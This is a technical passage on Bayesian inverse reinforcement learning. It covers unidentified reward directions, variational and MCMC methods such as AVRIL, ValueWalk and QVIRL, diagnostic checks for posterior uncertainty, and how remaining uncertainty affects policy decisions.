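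A factorized normal q works badly with flat directions, because they make rewards strongly correlated. In the two-action example, let r_a and r_b have independent N(0, 1) priors, and suppose the demonstrations have determined d to within 0.2. The posterior is then a long, narrow ridge along which both rewards rise or fall together. The divergence heavily penalizes q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. Because q cannot tilt to follow the ridge, it has to be small enough to fit inside.

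For a normal posterior, the optimal factorized distribution gives each reward the variance it would have if all the other rewards were known. If r_b were known, r_a would be known to within about 0.2, since r_a = r_b + d. The resulting standard deviations are:

| Quantity | Exact posterior | Factorized approximation |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| m, the mean of the two rewards | 0.71 | 0.14 |
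| d, their difference | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The approximation makes the flat part look five times as certain as it is, and makes the identified part look somewhat less certain than it is. More demonstrations make the error in the standard deviation of r_a worse. After a thousand choices, d is known to within 0.07, and the factorized standard deviation of r_a is also 0.07, but the correct one is still 0.71.

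A factorized distribution with the right width for each reward would still misstate the uncertainty. It would give r_a and r_b standard deviations of 0.71 each, but treating them as independent would imply a standard deviation of 1.0 for d, which loses most of the information from the demonstrations.

### AVRIL

Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, made variational Bayesian IRL fast enough for large problems. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. Another outputs a single set of Q-values, which takes the place of repeated planning. Training maximizes the sum of three terms:

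- the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the Q-values
- minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward distribution to the prior
- λ times the log density that the reward distribution gives to the reward implied by the Q-values, Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a')

The demonstrations affect the reward distribution only through the single set of Q-values. To see what this does to the width, take one transition with a N(0, τ²) prior, and suppose that the reward distribution is centered on the implied reward and has variance v. The parts of the objective that contain v are

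½ log v − v/(2τ²) − (λ/2) log v,

and for λ below 1 their maximum is at v = (1 − λ)τ². At λ = 0 the distribution is as wide as the prior. At λ = 0.5 its standard deviation is 71% of the prior's, and at λ = 1 it is zero. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula. If the implied reward lies away from the center, the distribution is somewhat wider, and the value of λ at which it collapses also depends on how often an implementation counts each term.

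Bajgar and colleagues observed this sensitivity in a three-by-three gridworld, where they compared a version of AVRIL that was given the environment's dynamics with samples from the true posterior. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight of the nine. They point out that the AVRIL paper gives no guidance on how to choose λ.

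The Q-values in this experiment stayed very close to zero, yet the actions they predicted fit the demonstrations. Good predictions of behavior are therefore weak evidence that the reward distribution is right.

### ValueWalk

Computing the optimal Q-values for a given reward requires planning, but the reverse takes only one application of the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max_a' Q(s', a')].

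*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) presents an MCMC sampler called ValueWalk. It proposes a set of Q-values, computes the reward that would produce them, and evaluates the prior at that reward and the likelihood at those Q-values. A determinant corrects the prior density for the change of variables, so the rewards computed from the accepted Q-values are samples from the usual reward posterior.

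The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the log posterior to propose distant points that are still probable. ValueWalk uses the no-U-turn version, which automatically sets how far to move before each new draw.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with the original PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These are the seconds each method needed per effective sample:

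| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Using gradients makes sampling 13 times faster, and working with Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. In the nine-state gridworld, a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods' distributions for any single reward, so the faster method did not visibly distort the posterior there.

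The nine-state gridworld also shows that AVRIL can understate the uncertainty. The demonstrator starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, which has a reward of 10 and ends the episode. A hazard with a reward of −30 lies between the two corners. All the methods received 50 demonstrated steps and a normal prior with standard deviation 10. Several of AVRIL's reward distributions were much narrower than ValueWalk's, and they made the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard extremely improbable.

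The demonstrator never entered the hazard. The original AVRIL learns only from states in the demonstrations and does not use the dynamics, so it gave the hazard about the same reward as most other states. ValueWalk used the dynamics and inferred that the hazard was worse than the two cells below it. AVRIL's error went away when Bajgar and colleagues gave it the dynamics, and they note that ValueWalk would make the same error without the dynamics.

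The posterior for the goal state's reward covered both positive and mildly negative values. A demonstrator may head for the goal because it is good, or because every other state is bad and reaching the goal ends the episode. In ValueWalk's samples, the goal's reward is negative only when other rewards are negative too. AVRIL cannot represent this dependence, however wide its posterior for each state, because it treats the rewards of different states as independent.

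On three simulated control tasks, ValueWalk ran for between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. With more demonstrations, ValueWalk's predictions of actions became more certain and more accurate, but AVRIL's tended to become less certain. On the lunar landing task with few demonstrations, AVRIL gave the expert's actions an average log probability of about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.005%, even though only four actions were available.

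### QVIRL and the test on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues introduced Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) in 2026 to combine AVRIL's speed with a posterior closer to ValueWalk's. QVIRL fits a joint normal distribution to all the Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the reward distribution from it. Bajgar and colleagues consider the correlations crucial because demonstrations do not reveal a constant added to every Q-value in a state, and because the Bellman equation links the values of successive states.

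The tests used 100 random gridworlds with 64 states each. In each gridworld, the demonstrator provided five trajectories of five steps at β = 2. The reference was a set of 5,000 samples from ValueWalk. AVRIL had an advantage because its λ had been tuned on ten other gridworlds to bring it close to ValueWalk.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior |
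|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 0.49 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | 1.70 |

The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If AVRIL's intervals were centered correctly, coverage of 52% would mean its standard deviations were about 43% of the right size. But its means were also biased towards the prior.

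*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found the uncertainty estimates from Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request. Bajgar co-wrote that paper, ValueWalk and QVIRL, so this evidence against AVRIL comes from researchers who propose alternatives to it. The formula for v gives an independent reason to expect the problem.

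An analyst could reach 90% coverage by ignoring the demonstrations and reporting the prior, because the true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the methods used as their prior. Each record contained only 25 steps in a world of 64 states, which left many rewards nearly as uncertain as they were under the prior. The test therefore shows that QVIRL preserves prior uncertainty and AVRIL does not, but it is much weaker evidence that QVIRL narrows the posterior by the right amount where there are data. On predicted actions, QVIRL's average difference from ValueWalk was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below AVRIL's 0.25.

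QVIRL's objective, as printed, may overstate uncertainty even about the part of the reward that demonstrations identify. Standard variational inference averages the log-likelihood over q, but QVIRL averages each action's probability over q and then takes the logarithm. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-action example chooses a 70% of the time, with β = 1 and independent N(0, 1) priors. QVIRL's likelihood term is then maximized by any distribution over the reward difference d, however wide, that gives a an average choice probability of 70%. After unlimited choices, QVIRL's optimum puts d at about 1.0 ± 1.3, whereas the exact posterior converges to the single value 0.85.

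This error would hardly show in the 100 gridworlds, where the demonstrator seldom made different choices in the same state. It could matter in a long record of a noisy demonstrator's choices. For m, the flat part in this example, QVIRL's optimum is exactly the prior, which is correct.

### Gradients, coordinates and extra moves

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs far fewer steps than a random walk to explore a wide direction. For a N(0, 10²) direction with steps of 0.1, about 157 gradient steps move the chain to a nearly independent point, while the random walk needs 40,000 steps for each effective draw. Gradients don't help when the prior is improper, because the log posterior has no slope in a flat direction and the chain would keep moving in a straight line.

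Another remedy is to change the coordinates. If the sampler for the two-action example uses d and m instead of r_a and r_b, it can take steps of 0.2 in d and 10 in m, and cover both within a few dozen steps. The same change also fixes the factorized approximation, since d and m are independent under the posterior when the two rewards have equal prior variances. In larger problems, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can adapt to different widths through a setting called the mass matrix. Bajgar and colleagues tuned the step size but not this matrix in their ValueWalk experiments on control tasks.

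A sampler can also use flat directions to move faster. Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012, *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes*) study a demonstrator whose perceived value of each action includes normally distributed noise. A standard sampler for this model alternates between drawing the unobserved noisy values and drawing the value of each state. Each draw depends closely on the last, so the chain moves slowly. Singh and colleagues add a step that shifts all the noisy values by the same random amount and multiplies them by a random positive factor. This step never changes which action has the highest noisy value, so the observed choices remain equally probable.

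In one test with seven states and 50 recorded choices, the standard sampler estimated the mean value of one state at −3.56. The expanded sampler estimated it at −8.41, and versions with only the shift or only the scaling gave nearly the same estimate as the expanded sampler. The standard sampler failed even though it started closer to the correct values. Singh and colleagues had already fixed the sum of the state values at zero, so removing a flat direction by convention does not guarantee good mixing.

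### Drawing the flat part directly

The most direct remedy is to run the sampler only on θ, so that it never has to explore the flat part. Given θ, the posterior distribution of ψ is the conditional prior p(ψ | θ), which the analyst already knows. The sampler draws θ from p(θ | D), and for each draw the program samples ψ from p(ψ | θ) and combines the two into a reward. If the draws of θ have the right distribution, the joint distribution of θ and ψ is also exactly right.

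In the two-action example with prior variances 1 and 4, the program draws the reward difference d from its posterior, then draws the mean reward m from N(−0.3d, 0.8), and sets r_a = m + d/2 and r_b = m − d/2. Sampling m, the flat direction, takes one random number per sample.

With independent normal priors of equal variance, the same idea can correct an existing chain's samples along the shaping directions. The analyst removes each sampled reward's projection onto those directions, which leaves the identified part, then draws a fresh reward from the prior and adds its projection onto the same directions. In a problem with 100 states and four actions, this redraws each sample along 100 directions, so the sampler has to explore only the other 300. If the chain has covered those well, the analyst can apply the correction after the run.

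Bayesian REX needs a small change because of its unit-length constraint. The sampler would explore the 12 or fewer directions that affect the likelihood or the rule about the worst demonstration. For each draw, the program would pick a random direction in the space spanned by the remaining 52 or more and scale it so the full weight vector has length one. The step size would no longer affect the flat weights.

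Direct drawing works only for directions that are exactly flat. If the demonstrator has always chosen a, the posterior for d has a long tail that depends on both the prior and the likelihood, so a sampler still has to explore it. If an analyst treats a weakly informed direction as flat, the fresh draws discard the information the demonstrations gave about it.

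## How can one check which uncertainty was learned and which came from the prior?

An analyst needs a list of the flat directions to draw the flat part from its conditional prior. The list also lets the analyst test a sampler, because the correct posterior along those directions is known in advance. The checks below therefore start with the list, followed by a run without demonstrations and then the posterior.

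### Finding the flat directions

If the dynamics are known, so are the shaping directions. Take one state x, set Φ(x) = 1, and set the potential of every other state to 0. The expected reward of each state-action pair changes by

γP(x | s, a) − 1[s = x],

where the last term is 1 if s is x and 0 otherwise. Repeating this for every state gives |S| columns of numbers, and their combinations are all the shaping directions. In the stay-or-switch environment with γ = 0.9, the column for state 1 is −0.1 for staying in state 1, −1 for switching out of it, 0 for staying in state 2 and 0.9 for switching out of state 2. States where the task ends get no column.

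Computing the same columns a second way helps to catch programming errors. Lowering all the Q-values in state x by 1 and then converting the Q-values to rewards, as ValueWalk does, must change the rewards by exactly the column for x.

If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, a change in the weights is flat when the resulting change in reward is a combination of the |S| shaping columns. If no feature is a combination of the others, the number of flat directions is k + |S| minus the rank of the table containing both the feature columns and the shaping columns. The earlier example had one feature for being in state 1 and one for switching, which gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Adding a feature for being in state 2 gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, because raising both state weights by the same amount adds a constant to every reward.

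This calculation finds only shaping. The analyst has to add rewards in states the demonstrator can never reach, and any features it cannot affect.

The Fisher information offers a more automatic method. It measures how strongly the likelihood responds to a small change in the reward. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, each choice in state s contributes

β² × the variance of the change in Q(s, a) over the demonstrator's choice of a.

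A change that shifts all the Q-values in a state equally has zero variance, so the flat directions should appear as eigenvectors of the information matrix with eigenvalue zero. A computer can find these eigenvectors without any analysis of potentials.

In practice the eigenvalues are only near zero, and this can mislead in several ways:

- **Very reliable demonstrators.** With two actions, β = 1 and d = 10, the eigenvalue for d is 0.00009 per choice, so an analyst might classify d as flat. Under N(0, 1) priors, the Fisher information from 500 such choices suggests that the posterior keeps 96% of the prior variance of d. The exact posterior after 500 choices of a keeps only about 18%, because the record rules out small values of d.
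- **Approximate planning.** A planner that looks 20 steps ahead with γ = 0.9 fails to cancel 12% of the final potential, so flat directions look slightly informed.
- **Missing states.** If the analyst adds up the information only over recorded states, the zeros include directions that demonstrations from other states would inform.
- **Optimal demonstrators.** Their likelihood is constant except where the best action changes. The Fisher information is zero almost everywhere, although each choice reveals the sign of d.
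- **An unknown β.** The likelihood is then constant along the curve βd = constant, and an eigenvector only gives the curve's direction at one point. Using log β and log d as coordinates straightens it.

The size of an eigenvalue also depends on the units, so it has to be compared with the prior variance. In the normal model in Sosa and colleagues, if the prior variance is τ² and the data contribute information n, the posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + n), so the posterior keeps a fraction 1/(1 + nτ²) of the prior variance. If the eigenvalue for the whole record is 0.01, that fraction is about 99% when the prior standard deviation is 1 and about 1% when it is 100.

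One can settle a doubtful case by moving the reward a long way along the suspected direction and recomputing the choice probabilities. Adding 10 to *m* leaves them unchanged, while moving *d* from 10 to 0 lowers the log-likelihood of 500 choices of *a* by 347.

### Running the sampler without demonstrations

The next check is to delete the demonstrations, change nothing else, and run the sampler again. The likelihood is now constant, so the sampler should return the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that when only one data set is possible, their family of tests reduces to comparing two distributions. Without demonstrations there is only one possible data set, the empty one, so it is enough to compare the samples from one long run with the prior.

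A mismatch means either that the chain was too short or that the program uses a different prior from the one the analyst wrote down. A longer run fixes only the first problem. The second can come from a constraint inside the sampler, such as Bayesian REX's rule about the worst demonstration, or from a missing correction for a change of variables.

ValueWalk needs such a correction, a determinant that depends on which policy is optimal. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples in practice, but the omission can matter in a small problem. Suppose the four rewards in the stay-or-switch environment have independent normal priors with mean 0 and equal variances. Staying is then optimal in both states for 2.4% of the rewards drawn from the prior. Without the determinant, ValueWalk would return such rewards 22% of the time, and a run without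 demonstrations would reveal the error.

The run without demonstrations should use the same step size as the run with them. Many programs retune the step size for each run, and without data they will settle on large steps that cover the prior easily. A retuned run can still reveal a wrongly coded prior, but it doesn't test how well the sampler covers the prior with the small steps that the real posterior requires.

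The same run also shows what the prior implies about behavior. With β = 1 and N(0, 10²) priors on two rewards, the demonstrator picks the better action more than 99.3% of the time in 72% of draws. An analyst who expected frequent mistakes would want to change that prior before looking at any data.

### Comparing the flat part with its known answer

With demonstrations, the correct posterior for the identified part of the reward is usually unknown, but the flat part, along which the likelihood is constant, must still follow its prior conditional on the identified part. Any difference between the algorithm's samples and that conditional prior beyond sampling error is an error in the algorithm, whatever the demonstrations are.

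When the flat and identified parts are independent under the prior, the analyst can compare the flat part's prior and posterior directly. Otherwise, the analyst should compare the prior and posterior of a quantity whose distribution the demonstrations cannot change, such as 0.8r_a + 0.2r_b in the earlier example with unequal prior variances. With uniform priors on [−1, 1], m/(1 − |d|/2) should be uniform on [−1, 1]. In other models, the analyst can draw a new ψ from p(ψ | θ) for each sampled θ and compare these draws with the sampler's ψ values.

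In large problems, a single number can summarize the check across all shaping directions. With 100 states and independent N(0, 10²) priors on all the state-action rewards, the squared length of a sampled reward's projection onto the shaping directions should average 100 × 10² = 10,000. A much smaller average means that the sampler or approximation understates the uncertainty in those directions.

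Four hundred independent draws estimate a standard deviation to within about 3.5%, so a discrepancy of 10% is suspicious. Checking each reward separately can miss errors in how the rewards are correlated. In one of their case studies, Modrák and colleagues built a posterior with the right distribution for each parameter but no correlation between them. Checks on the separate parameters did not detect the error, but checks on the sum, the difference and the likelihood all did.

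An algorithm that ignores the demonstrations, as AVRIL almost did at low λ, passes this test perfectly because it returns the prior everywhere.

### Doubling the prior

To find out how much the demonstrations contributed, double the prior standard deviation of every reward and run the inference again. These are the exact posteriors for the two-action example at β = 1:

| Quantity and record | N(0, 1) priors | N(0, 2²) priors | Ratio of SDs |
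|---|---|---|---|
| m, any record | 0 ± 0.71 | 0 ± 1.41 | 2.0 |
| d, ten choices of a out of ten | 2.3 ± 0.86 | 3.8 ± 1.56 | 1.8 |
| d, seven out of ten | 0.74 ± 0.63 | 0.88 ± 0.70 | 1.1 |
| d, 700 out of 1,000 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 1.0 |
| r_a, 700 out of 1,000 | 0.42 ± 0.71 | 0.42 ± 1.41 | 2.0 |

If all the distributions are normal and the ratio is k, the prior supplied a fraction (1 − 1/k²)/0.75 of the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance). For seven choices out of ten, the fraction is roughly a quarter. A ratio near 2 does not prove that a direction is flat, because the ratio for d is also close to 2 after ten flawless choices. The list of flat directions distinguishes the two cases. The last row shows why checking individual rewards is a poor test, because r_a behaves as if the thousand choices had taught us nothing.

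*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of this check that needs less computation. The method raises the prior to a power α close to 1 and reweights the existing draws without rerunning the sampler. For a normal prior, this multiplies the prior's standard deviation by 1/√α. The method then does the same to the likelihood, which roughly imitates having more or fewer observations. If a quantity responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information about it. In the paper's simulated logistic regressions, sensitivity to the prior was high when the outcomes were completely or nearly separable, as in the record of ten flawless choices.

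Reweighting cannot replace doubling the prior's width, which corresponds to α = 1/4, because in a flat direction with a normal prior the weights have infinite variance once α is 1/2 or less. Even small changes are difficult when there are many flat directions. With 100 of them and α = 0.8, which widens the prior by 12%, the reweighted sample has an effective size of at most about 4% of the original draws.

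When the data inform only combinations of parameters, Kallioinen and colleagues suggest examining those combinations, which can be found with a method such as principal component analysis. For rewards, it is safer to use the directions calculated from the dynamics. Even with a perfect sampler, 400 independent draws in 100 directions where the likelihood is flat will contain some combination whose sample variance is only about a quarter of its true value, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the demonstrations had informed it.

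Doubling must work differently for priors without an adjustable standard deviation. For a uniform prior, the analyst doubles the bounds. Under a unit-length constraint, the analyst can widen only the constraint itself. Kallioinen and colleagues also caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear, which would be futile in a direction where the likelihood is flat.

### Separate convergence diagnostics

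R-hat and effective sample size are each computed for one quantity at a time, so an analyst has to choose which quantities to check. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains from widely spread starting points, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. It also recommends a separate effective sample size for the tails when the analyst reports intervals.

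For their small gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues report an R-hat of at most 1.01 for the reward of each state. This is good evidence that the chains converged in directions where the posterior is wide, but it can miss a failure to converge in a narrow direction. Suppose 1,000 choices have determined d to within 0.07, m has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the chains sample m well. If the chains' averages of d have a standard deviation of 0.2, R-hat for d is about 3. R-hat for r_a, which equals m + d/2, is only about 1.01, because the variation in m is much larger than the disagreement between chains about d.

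The analyst should therefore compute both diagnostics for identified quantities, such as the difference between two Q-values in the same state, and again for the coordinates along the flat directions:

| Identified quantities | Flat coordinates | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The chains agree everywhere, but the width in flat directions still comes from the prior. |
| Pass | Fail | Predictions in the same environment are usable. The reported widths of individual rewards are not, until the analyst redraws the flat part. |
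| Fail | Pass | The chains agree only where the prior decides the answer. The inference about the demonstrator has failed. |
| Fail | Fail | Nothing is usable yet. If longer runs keep spreading out along a flat direction, the prior may be improper. |

The case in the second row is common with random-walk samplers. Fixing one reward at zero would remove the diagnostic failure, but also the uncertainty that the analyst wanted to measure. It may not improve mixing either, since Florens and Simoni find that samplers can mix better on an unidentified model than on one with identifying restrictions.

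Passing an R-hat check is weaker evidence than failing one. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat did not detect the difference. It also missed a shifted chain when the target was a Cauchy distribution. The weight of an unseen feature has a Cauchy posterior if its prior is an independent Cauchy. Their newer R-hat, which uses the ranks of the draws, detects both problems. No version of R-hat detects chains that agree on the wrong distribution, so the comparison with the conditional prior is still necessary.

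### Why good calibration does not answer the question

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced the current form of simulation-based calibration, which tests an inference program on simulated data. The analyst draws a true reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations from it, runs the inference on them, and finds the rank of the true value among the posterior draws. If the inference is correct, each rank occurs about equally often over many repetitions.

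Suppose a faulty program ignores the record and returns draws from the prior. The true reward is also a draw from the prior, so every rank is still equally likely. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) describes this as a realistic failure that such a calibration test could not detect. Average coverage, as in the test on 100 gridworlds, has the same weakness.

Modrák and colleagues show that the blind spot comes from ranking only parameters. They recommend also ranking the likelihood of the simulated data, which depends on both the parameters and the data. When they tested a posterior equal to the prior, ranking the likelihood revealed the fault after a handful of simulations. In the two-action example with N(0, 1) priors and β = 1, the true reward gives a single simulated choice a higher probability than a draw from the prior does about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a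 draw from the correct posterior.

Because the likelihood does not depend on m, a program that samples d correctly but m far too narrowly would pass a likelihood-based calibration test. The analyst therefore has to rank the flat coordinates as well.

Passing the calibration check on every quantity shows only that a program computes the right posterior. For m, the right posterior is the prior, so calibration cannot distinguish a learned width from an assumed one. It also does not test whether the prior or the demonstrator model fits a real person. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to check the computation for the data actually observed, which is more relevant once there are demonstrations, but both limits remain.

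Calibration also takes a lot of computation because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes, it requires fitting the model many times. On the 144-state gridworld, a thousand simulations with 100 effective draws each would take about 21 hours with ValueWalk and 285 days with PolicyWalk. The comparison with the conditional prior needs one run.

### All the checks on one faulty sampler

Give r_a and r_b independent N(0, 10²) priors and suppose the demonstrator chooses a 700 times out of 1,000, with β = 1. An analyst runs four random-walk chains of 10,000 steps, all starting from (0, 0), and each proposal adds noise with standard deviation 0.05 to both rewards. Ignoring the short initial approach to the right value of d, the typical results are:

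| Quantity | Prior | Correct posterior | Sampler output | Correct posterior, prior SDs doubled | Sampler output, prior SDs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 ± 14.1 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| m | 0 ± 7.1 | 0 ± 7.1 | 0 ± 1.9 | 0 ± 14.1 | 0 ± 1.9 |

Someone who compared only the prior with the sampler's output would conclude that the demonstrations had removed almost three quarters of the uncertainty about m. The checks give a different picture:

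1. The only flat direction is m.
2. Without demonstrations but with the same step size, the sampler gives d a standard deviation of about 4.4 and m one of about 2.2. The correct values are 14.1 and 7.1, so the steps are too small to cover the prior.
3. With demonstrations, m should have a standard deviation of 7.1. The sampler's 1.9 is therefore an error, whatever the data were.
4. After doubling, d stays where it was, as it should. But m does not move either, because the chains are too short for the prior to affect them.
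5. R-hat is close to 1.00 for d, with about 5,000 effective draws. For m it is around 2, with only a few effective draws.

Doubling the prior is informative only if the sampler has already passed the comparison with the conditional prior. Without that check, the fourth result would wrongly suggest that the demonstrations had determined m. Here the analyst can keep the draws of d, replace m with fresh draws from N(0, 50), and double the prior again. The standard deviation of m then rises from 7.1 to 14.1.

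### What to report

Kallioinen and colleagues note that empirical Bayesian studies seldom report sensitivity analyses. A reader of a reward posterior needs at least the following:

- **The prior**, including any bounds, length constraints and dependence between rewards.
- **The demonstrator model and β**, with the reason for the value of β. If β has a prior, the report should state that too.
- **The normalization convention**, and whether the analyst applied it before or after inference.
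- **The flat directions**, how the analyst found them, and which assumptions, such as a state-only reward, removed others.
- **The contraction from prior to posterior in each direction**, or in each group of similar directions. Contraction is one minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance.

Contraction has to be measured along directions in reward space, because the variance of a single reward can combine learned and unlearned directions. In the stay-or-switch environment with equal normal priors, unlimited demonstrations reduce the variance of every reward by either 75% or 25%, which could suggest that they were partly informative in every direction. In fact, the variance falls by 100% in two directions and does not change in the other two.

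For the two-action example, once the analyst has corrected m, the whole report fits in a small table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prior | Independent N(0, 10²) on r_a and r_b |
| Demonstrator | Boltzmann, β = 1 by assumption |
| Convention | None |
| Flat direction | m, because a constant added to both rewards cancels |
| SD of d, prior to posterior | 14.1 to 0.07, contraction above 99.99% |
| SD of m, prior to posterior | 7.1 to 7.1, contraction zero |
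| Sampling | d from four chains, m drawn from its conditional prior |

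## When does the remaining uncertainty affect decisions, and what data would reduce it?

When demonstrations do not reduce uncertainty about the reward in some direction, that uncertainty matters for a choice between two policies only if the rewards that remain plausible differ in how they rank the policies or in the size of the gap between them. Uncertainty about shaping, scale and unseen features affects this comparison differently, and different data help reduce each.

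### Shaping and policy comparisons

Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −E[Φ(s₀)], where s₀ is the starting state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas et al., 2022) shows that for soft-optimal agents this holds for poor policies as well as for the best one. A policy whose return is within ε of the best under one reward is therefore also within ε of the best under every shaped version of that reward.

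Separate intervals on two policies' returns can hide how certain the difference between those returns is. In the stay-or-switch environment, the two policies' values stayed very uncertain although their difference was certain. The analyst should instead compute the difference between the two returns for each posterior sample and report the spread of those differences.

Uncertainty about shaping can also distort cautious planning. Consider a rule that scores each policy by its mean return minus two standard deviations. Suppose policy A has a return of exactly 0, and policy B's advantage over A has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The scores are 0 for A and −3 for B, so the rule picks A. If shaping then adds the same uncertain amount to both returns, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, independent of B's advantage, the scores become −20 for A and 1 − 2√104 ≈ −19.4 for B, so the rule picks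 B. The shaping term doesn't affect which policy is better, but its uncertainty is so large that the uncertainty about B's advantage has little effect on the scores.

Applying the rule to each policy's advantage over a fixed reference policy avoids this problem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses a difference in return, since it seeks a policy whose return is, with high probability, within ε of the best possible.

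All of this assumes that the dynamics stay the same. In the earlier example, someone walks to a café for coffee. Suppose that staying home is worth 0 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, many mornings of choices establish that w + 0.9k = 2, where w is the reward for the walk and k the reward for the coffee. The reward functions with w = 2, k = 0 and with w = −7, k = 10 both satisfy this equation. They predict the same behavior because they differ only by a potential of 10 at the café.

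If the café closes, the walk earns only w, and going out is optimal under one of the two rewards but not the other. With independent N(0, 10²) priors on w and k, the posterior for w is 1.1 ± 6.7, so the probability that the person should still go out is 57%. Under the same posterior, that probability was 100% while the café was open.

### Averaging rewards of different sizes

Uncertainty about the reward's scale can change a decision even when the environment stays the same. As in the earlier two-action example, rescaling sampled rewards before averaging them can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one reward, with probability 0.4, favors policy A by 10, and another, with probability 0.6, favors policy B by 1. On average A is better by 3.4, but if the analyst first rescales each reward so that the policies differ by 1, B is better by 0.2.

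The choice depends on whether the preference for A is more than 1.5 times as strong as the preference for B. Estimating this ratio from demonstrations requires an assumption about β.

An unknown scale doesn't change the best policy if it is independent of everything else about the reward, because it only multiplies the posterior mean reward by a positive number. But it matters if the planner has to weigh the reward against something in other units, such as the price of a repair.

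One way to avoid the problem is to ignore sizes. While collecting demonstrations, the method in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in each state chooses the action most likely to be optimal. Rescaling any sample doesn't change this choice. In the example, the method would pick B despite a 40% chance of losing 10.

### The mean reward or the most probable one?

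A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to its state and action. The policy's average return over the posterior therefore equals its return under the posterior mean reward. A planner who wants the highest expected return, and who will learn nothing more along the way, can plan for the mean reward.

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim objected to this practice. The mean averages over infinitely many rewards that are inconsistent with the observed behavior, so the best policy for the mean may also be inconsistent with it. They recommended using the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, which has the highest posterior density.

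Their example has five states in a row and γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in the others, so the first action is best in every state. The learner is given the best action in every state and infers only the two end rewards, which are restricted to values between 0 and 1. With normal priors centered on the true values, the policy for the posterior mean reward takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, while the policy for the MAP reward takes the best action in every state. With a uniform prior, the policy for the posterior mean is wrong in two states.

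This example puts the posterior mean at more of a disadvantage than it appears to. Choi and Kim say they set the prior mean to the true reward, but limiting the rewards to the range from 0 to 1 moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. The prior's peak stays at the true reward, which favors the MAP estimate. The demonstrations also provide little information about the leftmost state. If moves past either end leave the agent in place, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and the true reward would choose the better action there only 53% of the time, so one such choice is weak evidence against rewards under which the other action is better.

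The example shows that the mean can do badly for one particular true reward, but it does not refute the claim that the mean does best on average over the posterior.

Choi and Kim's gridworld experiments are a broader test because they drew the true weights from a known normal prior. With that prior and the same Boltzmann likelihood, the MAP policies lost less value than the mean policies in all four settings where Choi and Kim report both. The difference was large in one setting (a loss of 0.16 against 2.21) and much smaller in the others (0.45 against 0.54, 0.41 against 0.50, and 0.77 against 0.90). The MAP weights were also slightly closer to the true weights in each setting.

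If the model is correct, the exact posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. The posterior mean nevertheless did worse than MAP on distance in all four settings, which suggests that the mean was computed inexactly, that the demonstrator did not match the model, or that the result was due to chance, since each figure averages only ten data sets. Slow mixing is a plausible cause because the mean was estimated with an MCMC sampler. If so, MAP's advantage in these results comes more from how it is computed than from its being a better decision rule.

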